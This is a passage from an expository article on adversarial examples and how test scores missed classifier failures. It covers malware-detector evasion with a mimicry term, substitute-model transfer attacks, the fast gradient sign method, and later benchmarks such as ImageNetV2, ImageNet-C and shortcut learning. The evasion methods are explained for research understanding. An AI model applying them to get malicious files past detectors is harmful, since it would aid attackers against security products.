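Here the xᵢ are n files that the classifier labels harmless, and λ sets the strength of the term. The scale h is set to 10 keywords and is unrelated to the h in the network. The function k shrinks as the distance between x and xᵢ grows. A harmless file 10 keywords away contributes e^(−1), or about 0.37, and one 50 keywords away contributes about 0.007. This "mimicry" term draws the malicious file towards files that the classifier accepts, even where the score gives no direction.

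Adding the mimicry term made the attack succeed against the neural networks too. It made the attack less efficient against the linear classifier, because following the score alone was already the shortest route. The networks had seemed robust because the search without the term had failed to find inputs that evaded them. Years later, several defences for image classifiers looked strong for a similar reason.

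Biggio and colleagues also considered an attacker who can't see inside the classifier. This attacker collects 100 files, labels them using the target classifier, trains a substitute on those labels and attacks the substitute. The resulting files fooled the target almost as often as files made with full knowledge of it. But the attacker still knew which keywords the target counted and what type of classifier it was, and the 100 files came from the same collection as the target's training data.

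The 2013 paper's introduction states that classical performance evaluation is "not suitable to reliably assess the security of learning algorithms". Eight years earlier, Lowd and Meek had complained that most evaluations of spam filters ignored the adversary, and had written that nobody can know a filter's true effectiveness before it is in use.

### The dispute over priority

Biggio and Roli say the main misconception about the field is that it began in 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues presented their paper at a conference. They date the field to the spam research of 2004 and cite a 2007 workshop at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, as evidence of an established community. In their view, researchers working on deep networks later rediscovered substitute models and repeated gradient steps, which security researchers already had. Biggio made the same point in his 2025 keynote,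 where a slide reads "ML Security Did Not Start in 2014!"

Biggio and Roli are right about the publication dates, and the gradient attack on PDF detectors already worked on neural networks. They accept that the two groups made their discoveries independently.

Some of Biggio and Roli's own claims to priority are less secure. They describe the 2013 substitute attack as the first experiment to show transfer, but Barreno and colleagues describe a January 2004 talk in which John Graham-Cumming trained a second spam filter on feedback from the first and used it to find words that got spam past the original. Biggio and Roli also say their 2013 paper contained the first adversarial digits against nonlinear classifiers, but according to that paper, the digit classifier was linear. It was trained on 100 images to distinguish threes from sevens. When the attack used the mimicry term, the altered three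 looked like a mixture of the two digits.

A mixture of a three and a seven is very different from a photograph that looks unchanged. Szegedy and colleagues added, among other things, changes that people can't see. Spammers need a persuasive message and malware authors need a program that runs, and they don't mind if the changes are obvious. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues had expected that changing a label would require visible changes to the object or the background.

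Spam and malware filters face opponents who change the data to avoid detection. Image classifiers had no such opponents, since the photographs came from standard collections and nobody stood to make money from a misclassified one. The image results showed that vulnerability to evasion also existed in a task where nobody had been trying to exploit it. Before 2013, it was reasonable to think of evasion as a problem for security products.

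The image classifiers attacked later were also much better. A sceptic could have blamed the PDF results on a small network that had learned from 500 files and used only keyword counts. Biggio and colleagues themselves questioned whether anyone could detect malicious PDFs from their structure alone, so a natural response would have been to look for better features. This was not an option for AlexNet, which had learned its features directly from the pixels.

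## Why standard evaluation missed the failures

A badly chosen list of keywords could explain the malware detectors' failures, but not AlexNet's. Between 2014 and 2017, researchers and journalists offered several other explanations and disagreed mainly about what a high test score implied.

### Reactions in 2014 and 2015

Early coverage treated the result as a defect of deep neural networks. In *The Flaw Lurking In Every Deep Neural Net* on Slashdot, mikejuk (2014) asked what would happen if a self-driving car's network mistook a pedestrian for a clear road. In KDnuggets' *Does Deep Learning Have Deep Flaws?* (2014), master's student Ran Bi suggested that all neural networks might have the flaw, possibly including the human brain. She worried about security devices and banking systems because even rare failures do happen.

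The worry about security was reasonable, but the problem isn't specific to deep networks. Linear digit classifiers had also failed in the 2013 experiments, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* soon reported a more striking failure in logistic regression, a linear model. The model told threes from sevens with an error rate of 1.6%, but the rate rose to 99% when the attack changed every pixel by 0.25. Changes of that size are visible, but people can still read the digits easily. Because linear classifiers fail too, the cause can't be that nonlinear classifiers naturally behave nonlinearly, which was one Slashdot commenter's explanation.

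A second result reached the press that winter. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) looked for images that mean nothing to people but that a network labels with confidence. They mutated images at random and kept each mutant that made an ImageNet network more confident. Some of the final images were abstract patterns and others looked like television static, yet the network was over 99% confident that they showed school buses, peacocks or cheetahs. The "school bus" consisted of yellow and black stripes, and Slate's *State-of-the-Art Artificial Intelligence Can’t Tell What’s in These Simple Pictures* (2015) concedes that a person who squints can see the resemblance. The article therefore goes too far when it says the findings show that computer vision and human vision are "nothing alike".

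Clune told Slate that at a conference in December 2014, more experienced researchers found the results understandable, even if they might have predicted something else, while newer ones were surprised that such powerful algorithms could be so wrong. He thought this reflected an influx of people who used ready-made networks without having built any. This is one author's impression of one conference, but it fits what others wrote at the time.

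Zachary Lipton, then a PhD student, argued that the results should shock only people who expected networks to have human-like cognition. In *(Deep Learning’s Deep Flaws)’s Deep Flaws* (KDnuggets, 2015), he pointed out that nearly all machine-learning methods fail on inputs chosen to defeat them. For example, setting one feature to an extreme value can change the label in a logistic regression model with thousands of features. The comparison is imperfect, as he partly acknowledged, because a pixel can't take an extreme value and the 2013 attack made only small changes, but the result for threes and sevens supports his conclusion.

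Radial basis function networks, which give confident answers only near particular points they have learned, were a partial exception to this weakness. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, one such network mislabelled 55.4% of attacked digits, but its average confidence in those errors was only 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for an ordinary neural network. However, networks of this type generalise poorly. If nearly every useful method has the weakness, nobody can avoid it by switching methods, so the fact that it is common is hardly reassuring about test scores.

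Lipton also thought that an attacker would need access to the model, which a spammer is unlikely to have for Google's filter. This was his weakest point, because Lowd and Meek had already shown that sending test messages can be enough, and Szegedy and colleagues had found that adversarial examples transfer between networks. Goodfellow, in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* (2015), replied that attackers can train their own model and use the examples that fool it. These examples would often fail, though, since even the enlarged changes in the 2013 digit experiments fooled the second network less than half the time.

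Shalizi's explanation was that "the network is doing exactly what it's designed to do". Training reduces the average loss on n images, which is the same as reducing the expected loss under the distribution

(1/n) Σ δ(x − xᵢ)

Training measures error under the empirical distribution, which places a probability of 1/n on each training image xᵢ and zero everywhere else, so it doesn't penalise anything the network does in the gaps between the images. These gaps would be enormous with any training set. AlexNet takes 150,528 input values, and even if each could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2^150,528 possible images. Shalizi's notes describe 10 million images as far fewer than the number of input dimensions, which is wrong for AlexNet, but the gaps are enormous even when the images outnumber the dimensions.

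This explains why training didn't prevent the failures, but not why they occur. New test images also lie in the gaps, and the network labels most of them correctly. Some other property of the network must make it do well on new photographs and badly on optimised ones.

Goodfellow was more hopeful than the others. He called adversarial examples a "recalcitrant problem" but thought that work on them would be useful even without an attacker, because training on them also reduces errors on ordinary test images. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports that such training cut a digit network's test error from 0.94% to 0.84%, or ten fewer mistakes on 10,000 test images. A larger network went from 1.14% to an average of 0.782% over five training runs, which tied the best earlier method. The error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

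The gains on ordinary images were small and came from an easy task. The gain under attack was large, but it was measured with the same fast attack that had supplied the training examples. Two years later, Goodfellow and Papernot wrote in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (2017) that slower attacks with many steps usually still fool networks trained this way.

### Why the failures went unseen

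The simplest explanation is that random sampling almost never produces an adversarial example. Szegedy and colleagues stated this more firmly in an early draft, quoted by another Slashdot commenter, than in the final paper. They pictured the failures as rare and scattered, but *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* showed how random changes can also miss failures that fill a broad region.

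Take a linear classifier whose score is the sum of each pixel value xᵢ times its weight wᵢ. An attacker who may change each pixel by ε should raise the pixels with positive weights and lower the others, or do the reverse. If the n weights have average size m, the score changes by

ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical change is ε√(w₁² + … + wₙ²). This equals εm√n when all the weights have the same size. In that case the attacker's change is √n times as large, which is 28 times for an MNIST digit and about 388 times for an input the size of AlexNet's.

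Suppose that changing a digit's label requires moving its score by a quarter of the most an attacker can move it. A perturbation with random signs would have to move the score by seven times its typical amount, which by Hoeffding's inequality happens less than once in ten billion tries. Yet the failures are contiguous, filling the whole region on the far side of a flat boundary.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argued that neural networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear to be vulnerable to adversarial examples, as linear models are. In one experiment, as an image of a digit was moved further in the attack direction, the network kept misclassifying it over a long, unbroken stretch. At least along that line, this is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples occur only in tiny pockets.

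Meaningless images that fool a network, however, aren't rare. The same paper reports that a digit network, given 10,000 images of random noise, assigned some digit a probability above 50% for 98.35% of them. Goodfellow mentioned another network that classified about 70% of its noise images as horses. Anyone could have found these errors in minutes without an optimiser. Standard test sets missed them because every test image belongs to one of the categories, so the score can't measure what a network does with an image that belongs to none.

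Researchers' robustness checks were misleading too. Training on shifted or mirrored images raised test scores, which seemed to confirm that the networks were stable, and the 2013 digit networks had performed well on images with random noise. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* describes two control networks, one trained on digits with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, and the other on digits with random changes of up to ε per pixel. Their error rates under attack were 86.2% and 90.4%, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise. Even training on random noise gave almost no protection, so passing a noise test was poor evidence that a network could resist an attack.

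Someone had to run an optimiser on the input to find the failures near ordinary photographs. The tools were available, since the search uses the same kind of gradient as training, but computer-vision researchers had little reason to try it. Léon Bottou said in a 2015 conference keynote, *Two big challenges in machine learning*, that progress over the previous few decades had come from a single type of experiment, in which researchers train on one set of data and report performance on another. He contrasted this with physics and biology, where researchers must work much harder to design experiments and interpret the results.

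Spammers had exposed the failures of spam filters, but no one outside the laboratory was doing the same for object recognisers. High scores also made a search for failures seem unnecessary. Goodfellow wrote that, until recently, nearly any input could fool an object recogniser, and researchers were more surprised by its successes than its failures. Once scores on some benchmarks reached human level, they began to expect human-like behaviour on other inputs too. This expectation had also affected research methods. According to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, many vision researchers used the distance between two images in a network's internal features to measure how similar the images look to people. The adversarial images showed that this measure was flawed, because the network could put two pictures that people couldn't tell apart into different classes.

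Two classifiers can agree on nearly every photograph in a test set while relying on different features. Their scores don't reveal which features they use, so similar scores don't imply similar perception. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* compared such classifiers to a "Potemkin village", a false front that works on natural data, and concluded that they had not learned the true concepts behind the labels. The failures show that the networks' categories differ from ours, but in 2014 they didn't yet show what the networks had learned instead.

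Standard evaluation missed the failures near ordinary images mainly because it did not search for them. A larger test set or more random noise would almost certainly have missed them too.

### Testing and verification

In 2017 Goodfellow and Papernot described the problem using software engineering's distinction between testing and verification. Testing means running a system under several conditions and watching for defects. Verification means giving a compelling argument that the system will not misbehave under a very broad range of conditions. Both can be limited to natural inputs or extended to any input an attacker might choose.

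| | Natural inputs | Inputs an attacker chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Accuracy on a test set | Accuracy under particular attacks |
| Verification | Bounds from statistical learning theory | Proof that no allowed change alters the label |

Machine learning had relied mainly on testing models with ordinary inputs, while a security guarantee requires verification, which means proving that a model handles adversarial inputs correctly. Testing against attacks isn't enough, because a network that resists one attack may fail under a stronger one. Goodfellow and Papernot wrote that the field should verify models but so far only knew how to test them.

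They argue that a test which finds n failing inputs shows only that at least n exist, whereas security needs an upper limit. They call this a lower bound on the "failure rate", which is a little loose, because Hoeffding's inequality gives both upper and lower limits on the average error rate for random inputs. Testing gives only a lower limit on the total number of failing inputs and on robust risk. For example, the 17.9% error rate after adversarial training means an attacker with that perturbation budget can defeat the network on at least 17.9% of the test digits, but the true figure could be as high as 100%.

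Goodfellow and Papernot connected the problem to a remark by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra: "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." Dijkstra said this at a 1969 NATO conference on software engineering, in reply to Alan Perlis, who had said that a number of well-chosen test cases would be enough.

Dijkstra explained the remark in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1969). His university had a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. Testing all 2^54 possible pairs, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of these multiplications in its lifetime, but nobody could know in advance which ones, so it had to be right for all of them. Testing only a sample might miss whole classes of critical cases. He concluded that showing convincingly that a mechanism is correct requires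 using its internal structure rather than treating it as a black box.

The remark has exceptions. Hillel Wayne notes in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* that trying every input proves correctness when there are few enough of them. Image classifiers have far too many possible inputs for this. If each of the 784 pixels in one MNIST digit may either stay the same or move by one brightness step, that digit alone has at least 2^784 versions, or about 10^236.

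The analogy is also weaker because arithmetic defines the correct answer for every multiplication, but no formula defines what a cat looks like. Bottou illustrated this by comparing the task of deciding whether a shape is connected with that of deciding whether it represents a mouse. A programmer can write an algorithm for the first task and prove it right, because connectedness has an exact mathematical definition. People use machine learning for the second because no such definition exists. One therefore can't state what it would mean for an image classifier to be correct on every input, let alone prove that it is.

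One can state a narrower requirement, that the classifier's label must not change within a given distance of a given image. At the NATO conference, Bernard Galler asked whether anyone had applied engineers' worst-case testing to software, and Peter Lucas replied that he couldn't see any way to specify the worst cases. A perturbation budget, which sets the allowed distance, does specify them, but only near images whose labels are already known. The requirement leaves out most of what people mean by recognising a cat.

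### Which claims about test scores survived

A test score estimates only average accuracy, so the 2013 experiments did not show that any published score was wrong. Reported improvements from one model to the next also remained valid if read as improvements in average accuracy.

The experiments showed that a network can label an image correctly yet mislabel images almost identical to it, and that a network unaffected by random noise can still fail under other changes of the same size. Claims of human-level accuracy still held for particular test sets, but they no longer supported the conclusion that networks see as people do.

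Bottou called the guarantee that a trained model offers a "weak contract". A sorting routine sorts whatever data a programmer gives it, however strange, but an object recogniser's promised error rate of less than 1% holds only for a particular test set. A programmer who uses the recogniser on different kinds of images may get nonsense, and retraining it on new data may or may not help.

Researchers disagreed about how often this matters without an attacker. Goodfellow and Papernot wrote that testing on natural inputs is clearly sufficient for traditional applications, and Goodfellow had said earlier that adversarial examples are very unlikely to occur naturally. The noise experiments make this plausible for optimised changes, although natural variation in photographs differs from random pixel noise.

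Bottou had a different objection to relying on natural test inputs. Researchers collect large datasets automatically, without checking that the images match the conditions in which people will use the system, so he considered all such datasets biased. If he was right, a test score could be a poor guide even to average performance on ordinary, unaltered photographs.

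## New test sets that checked the old scores

Researchers could check Bottou's suspicion without an attacker by collecting new photographs in the same way as the old ones and running existing classifiers on them. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Every model scored lower on the new images, but their ranking barely changed.

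### Repeating ImageNet and CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues drew new images from the larger collection that the dataset's makers had used, and two graduate students on the team did the labelling that students had done for the original. For ImageNet, they returned to the photo-sharing site Flickr for pictures uploaded in about the same period as the originals. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, picked out the images that showed a given class from grids of 48 candidates.

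At least ten workers saw each image, and the share who picked it is its selection frequency. The grids also contained original ImageNet images, so the researchers could choose new images with similar selection frequencies. They then removed wrongly labelled images by hand. They ended up with 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, and the ImageNet set is now called ImageNetV2.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points |
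|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, random features (not a deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

Recht and colleagues split the change in error into three parts. Let S and S′ be the old and new test sets, D and D′ the distributions they came from, and L the error rate on each:

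L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

The first part is the effect of reusing the same test set through years of tuning. The second is any real difference between the two distributions. The third is chance variation in which images were sampled, which is about one point at most with 10,000 images.

If reuse were to blame, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came after the most tuning. In fact they lost slightly less. The new scores closely followed a straight line:

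ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

On the second line, models with old scores of 90% and 95% have new scores of about 79.4% and 87.9%, so a 5-point lead grows to 8.5 points.

This is good evidence that test accuracy is useful for choosing between models. Years of competition on the same images had produced models that were better on other images too. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't rule out a kind of overfitting that affects every model equally. But the old scores were poor forecasts of the error rate on new photographs. The best ImageNet model made errors on 17.1% of the old images and 27.8% of the new ones.

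### Why the scores fell

The change in accuracy seems to depend mostly on how the researchers picked the images. When they took the ten candidates per class with the highest selection frequencies, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original set. When they sampled from all candidates with a frequency of at least 0.7, it was 3.2 points lower, and when they matched the original set's frequencies, it was 11.8 points lower. All three sets came from the same Flickr pool, and the researchers had checked the labels in each. The 14-point spread is about as large as the spread among all the post-AlexNet convolutional networks they tested.

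Recht and colleagues sketched how a shift can lower every score and keep the order. Suppose that each model has a skill s, and that the difficulty of the images follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². If a model's chance of being right depends on skill minus difficulty in a suitable way, its accuracy is

Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. Harder images mean a larger μ, which lowers accuracy for every model, but the more skilled model stays ahead. They offered this as an illustration and not as the true explanation.

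Matching the selection frequencies was also harder than it looked, because ten workers give only a noisy estimate. Some of the images that seemed to match were less recognisable ones whose estimates were too high by chance. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) measured the frequencies again in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* and corrected for the bias, which left 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained. Most of the drop came from new images that were harder than their makers had intended.

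Wrong labels complicate both test sets. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and a third of the images showed more than one class. They also estimated that at least 436 of ImageNetV2's labels are wrong, using images on which two strong models agreed. On ImageNet, the models' shared answer was wrong for 4.74% of these images, judged by the corrected labels. On ImageNetV2, the shared answer differed from the set's own labels for 11.15%, and they attributed the excess to wrong labels. This assumes that the two models are as accurate on the new photographs as on the old ones, which is the point in dispute, so the estimate can't explain away the drop in accuracy.

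The 2019 accuracies are out of date. The best model that Volkov and colleagues tested scores 91.3% on the original labels, so label errors now matter a great deal in interpreting the remaining 8.7%.

### Damaged images

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet's validation images, including noise, blur, snow, fog and pixelation, each at five levels of severity. For each kind, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a model's error rates over the five levels and divide the sum by AlexNet's. The mean corruption error is the average of these ratios over all 15 kinds, as a percentage. A relative version first subtracts each model's error rate on undamaged images, so it compares how much accuracy the models lose.

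| Network | Error on clean images | Mean corruption error | Relative version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

ResNet-50 made fewer errors than AlexNet on damaged images, but only because it made fewer on clean ones. The damage raised its error rate slightly more than AlexNet's. DenseNet-121 was worse than ResNet-50 on clean images and better on damaged ones, so ranking models by test accuracy was less reliable here than on new photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that supposedly superhuman classifiers were "decidedly subhuman".

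That was fair in 2019 but is now out of date. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that models now learn from huge collections of web images, which already contain plenty of blur and compression, so a high score on ImageNet-C may only mean that a model was trained on similar damage. They designed six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and compared models with 19 people in a laboratory. The best models matched or beat the best people. The task had only 16 broad classes and people saw each image for 2.5 seconds, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that vision models cope only with familiar damage.

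### Equal scores from unequal models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that two networks with the same design, training data and score are not necessarily interchangeable. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. The score then doesn't determine how the chosen model behaves in other settings.

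One of their examples is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. An epidemic with β = 0.3 and D = 10 and one with β = 0.7 and D = 2 both grow at a rate of 0.2 a day, so early case counts fit both equally well. Yet in the standard model, the first peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with under 5%.

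D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. On ImageNet, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On severely pixelated images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's ImageNet score barely predicted its score on the pixelated images.

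The size of the effect depends on the test. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in varied settings, the standard deviation was only 0.2 points. Ten models for diagnosing eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera not used in training than on the standard test, though there were only 287 such images. For ten skin-disease models, most of the variation between skin types could have been due to chance.

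Researchers still have to allow for variation between random seeds when they compare models. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds this variation to the usual statistics for medical imaging, and calculates that more evidence is then needed to say that one model beats another.

### Shortcuts

A model may also do well on a test for a reason its designers never intended. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions.

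Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems to study how well pneumonia detectors work at new sites. As Geirhos and colleagues recount, the model did surprisingly badly on scans from hospitals it hadn't seen. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because pneumonia rates differ between hospitals.

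In an invented example, two hospitals supply equal numbers of scans, and pneumonia appears in 35% of the first hospital's scans and 1% of the second's. A model that used only the token, and rated every scan from the first hospital as riskier, would rank a random sick patient above a random healthy one about 79% of the time, counting ties as half. A held-out test from the same two hospitals would not reveal the problem, because the token predicts pneumonia there too. Within a single hospital, the model would do no better than chance.

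More test images from the same source would only confirm the 79%. The remedy is to test on images where the shortcut no longer predicts the label, for example images from a third hospital, but someone has to suspect the shortcut first. That is harder when people can't see the useful feature.

Shortcuts haven't gone away. In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026), the hardest background pairing lowered classifiers' accuracy by about 7 points compared with random pairings, on photographs not used in earlier rounds of the experiment. The evidence from vision-language models is more mixed. In *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026), a simple classifier given only the question, without the picture, got 67.3% on a set of human-labelled pairs. The vision-language model under study got 87.4%, and 84.8% on the pairs where the wording points to the wrong answer, so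 it mostly didn't need to rely on the wording.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a large language model that can answer an easy question will do so every time. The benchmark has 544 elementary questions, in families of four close variants. In one question, the model is shown a picture of coffee mugs and must say how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The team built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries.

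The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and close variants, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. When one success in four was enough, all five reached 100%.

Kelly and colleagues argue that standard benchmarks measure a model's ceiling (what it can do on a single try or the best of several) but don't show its floor (what it can be relied on to do). People who automate a task care more about the floor.

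Part of the fall is arithmetic. If each answer independently has a 97% chance of being right, four in a row will all be right only 88.5% of the time (0.97⁴). The lower figure therefore mostly reflects the same errors, counted in a way that matters to users, rather than a new weakness. It is still informative, because a model that always failed on the same 3% of questions would also average 97%, and users could learn to avoid those questions. About 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so the errors have some pattern.

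Tests built from models' failures risk selecting mislabeled examples. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) found that among the ImageNet images that all of 66 classifiers get wrong, 61% of those with a clear verdict had a wrong label. On ImageNetV2 the share was 67%. The exam's filter was far milder, and its high single-try scores mean that few of its answer keys can be wrong. But a strict measure magnifies the effect of any wrong keys. If 11 of the 544 were wrong, each in a different family, a flawless model could score only about 92%.

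### Shift, inconsistency and worst-case error

People often call all of these failures a lack of "robustness", although they need different tests.

| Failure | What happens | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | Inputs in use differ from the test inputs, and average accuracy changes | Score a fresh sample from the conditions of use |
| Inconsistency | The model gives different answers to the same question or a trivial variant | Repeat questions and vary them |
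| Worst-case error | Some allowed change to an input causes an error, however rare such changes are | Search for the change, or prove that none exists |

A classifier can be consistent without being accurate, as when it labels every picture "cat", and its average accuracy can hold steady while its labels for individual images change. Hendrycks and Dietterich made short sequences in which an image changes slightly from frame to frame. They had not chosen the frames to fool the network they tested, ResNet-18, but when the change was in scale, it switched its label between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time.

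Reducing one of these failures doesn't necessarily reduce another. Recht and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist small worst-case changes, and its accuracy on the new photographs was almost exactly what its ordinary test score predicted. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that adversarial logit pairing, a defence that attackers had already broken, still reduced label switching by about 41% on a smaller version of their frame sequences.

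Despite its name, the "floor" in Humanity's First Exam measures consistency across four versions of each question. The versions are fixed in advance, and nobody searches for the one a given model is most likely to fail, so a model could pass all four every time and still fail a fifth.

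## Experiments on what networks and people respond to

Searching for failing inputs can show that almost every image has a very similar image that a classifier gets wrong, but it can't show what in the image the classifier was responding to. Researchers studied this with experiments on networks and later on people.

### Linear responses and the fast gradient sign method

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* attributed the failures to the near-linearity of neural networks, which lets many tiny pixel changes add up to a large change in the score.

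Suppose every weight in a linear classifier is 0.1 or −0.1 and an attacker can change each pixel by 0.01. Each change moves the score by 0.001. The attacker can make these changes add up to 0.1 over 100 pixels, 0.78 over an MNIST digit, and about 151 over an input the size of AlexNet's. If the correct label leads by 2, the attacker can make the classifier mislabel only the largest image.

This exaggerates the danger to large images, because their ordinary scores would also be larger with the same weights. If the weights instead shrink as the image grows, so that their squares always add up to 1, the three totals are 0.1, 0.28 and 3.9. They grow more slowly, but the attack still overturns a lead of 2 in the largest image.

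Neural networks aren't linear, but designers build them from parts that behave almost linearly, because such networks are easier to train. Near a given image, the slope of the loss for each pixel can therefore stand in for a weight. This is the idea behind the fast gradient sign method, which adds to the image x the change

η = ε · sign( ∇ₓ J(θ, x, y) )

Here J is the loss, θ the network's parameters, y the correct label, and ∇ₓ J the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel. The sign function keeps only the sign of each slope, so the attack raises a pixel by ε if the slope is positive and lowers it by ε if the slope is negative. For a linear model with two classes, this is the most damaging change within an L∞ budget of ε, but for a network it is only an approximation.

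With ε at 0.25, the method raised the error rate on digits to 99.9% for a linear classifier and 89.4% for a neural network. With ε at 0.1, a network for classifying CIFAR-10 photographs mislabelled 87.15% of them and gave its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

The best-known adversarial example comes from the same paper. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, correctly labelled a photograph of a panda. The attack then changed every pixel value by 0.007, about one brightness step. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues recount in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) that the network labelled the altered picture a gibbon with high confidence. The error rates are much better evidence, because this is only one picture.

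The success of such a crude method supports the linear explanation. If the loss curved sharply around each image, slopes measured at the image would soon point the wrong way. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* also compared the wrong labels that different models gave to the same altered digits. When a neural network and a linear classifier were both wrong, they gave the same label 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for the neural network and a radial basis function network, which is much less linear.

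The same paper tested two rival ideas. The first was that the failures were quirks of single networks, so averaging several networks should remove them. An average of twelve still had an error rate of 91.1% when the attack used all twelve networks, and 87.9% when it used only one. The second was that a generative model, which learns what the images themselves look like, would resist such attacks. One such model had an error rate of 0.88% on ordinary digits and 97.5% on attacked ones.

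Linearity explains adversarial examples only in part. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues pointed out that some adversarial examples occur where a network is not behaving linearly, and that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust. Linearity also explains only how small effects add up, not why a network gives any weight to patterns that look like noise.

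### Useful patterns that people can't see

Ilyas and colleagues proposed that networks use these patterns because they really do predict the label. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

so that on average it points to the correct class. It is robustly useful if it still does so after the worst allowed change:

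E[ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

A feature that meets the first condition but falls below zero on the second is useful but non-robust. Suppose one corner pixel has the value 0.51 in every picture of a cat and 0.49 in every picture of a dog. A classifier that used only this pixel would get every test image right. Ordinary training does not favour features such as ears over the pixel, even though an attacker who could change the pixel by 0.02 would make this classifier wrong every time.

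To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training set in two ways. The first was meant to keep only robust features:

1. Train a network adversarially, so that it relies mostly on features that survive small changes.
2. Take a training image, and start from a different training image chosen at random.
3. Adjust the pixels of the second image until the robust network's last internal layer responds to it as it does to the first.
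4. Give the result the first image's label, and repeat for the whole training set.
5. Train a new network on these images in the ordinary way, with no attacks.

As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in step 1. The table shows accuracy on the original test images.

| Training | Unaltered images | Attack, L2 budget 0.25 | Attack, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
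| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt with the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt with an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the robust images produced a network with some resistance to attack, even though the training included no adversarial examples. The vulnerability therefore depends on the data as well as the training method. But the new network was far less robust than the one used to build its training images.

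The second experiment is the more surprising one:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, pick a new label, either at random or by moving one place down the list of classes, so that every bird becomes a "cat".
3. Change the image within an L2 budget of 0.5 so that the network gives it the new label. This is about 2.3 brightness steps per value, and a person still sees a bird.
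4. Train a second network from scratch on the altered images with their new labels.
5. Test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

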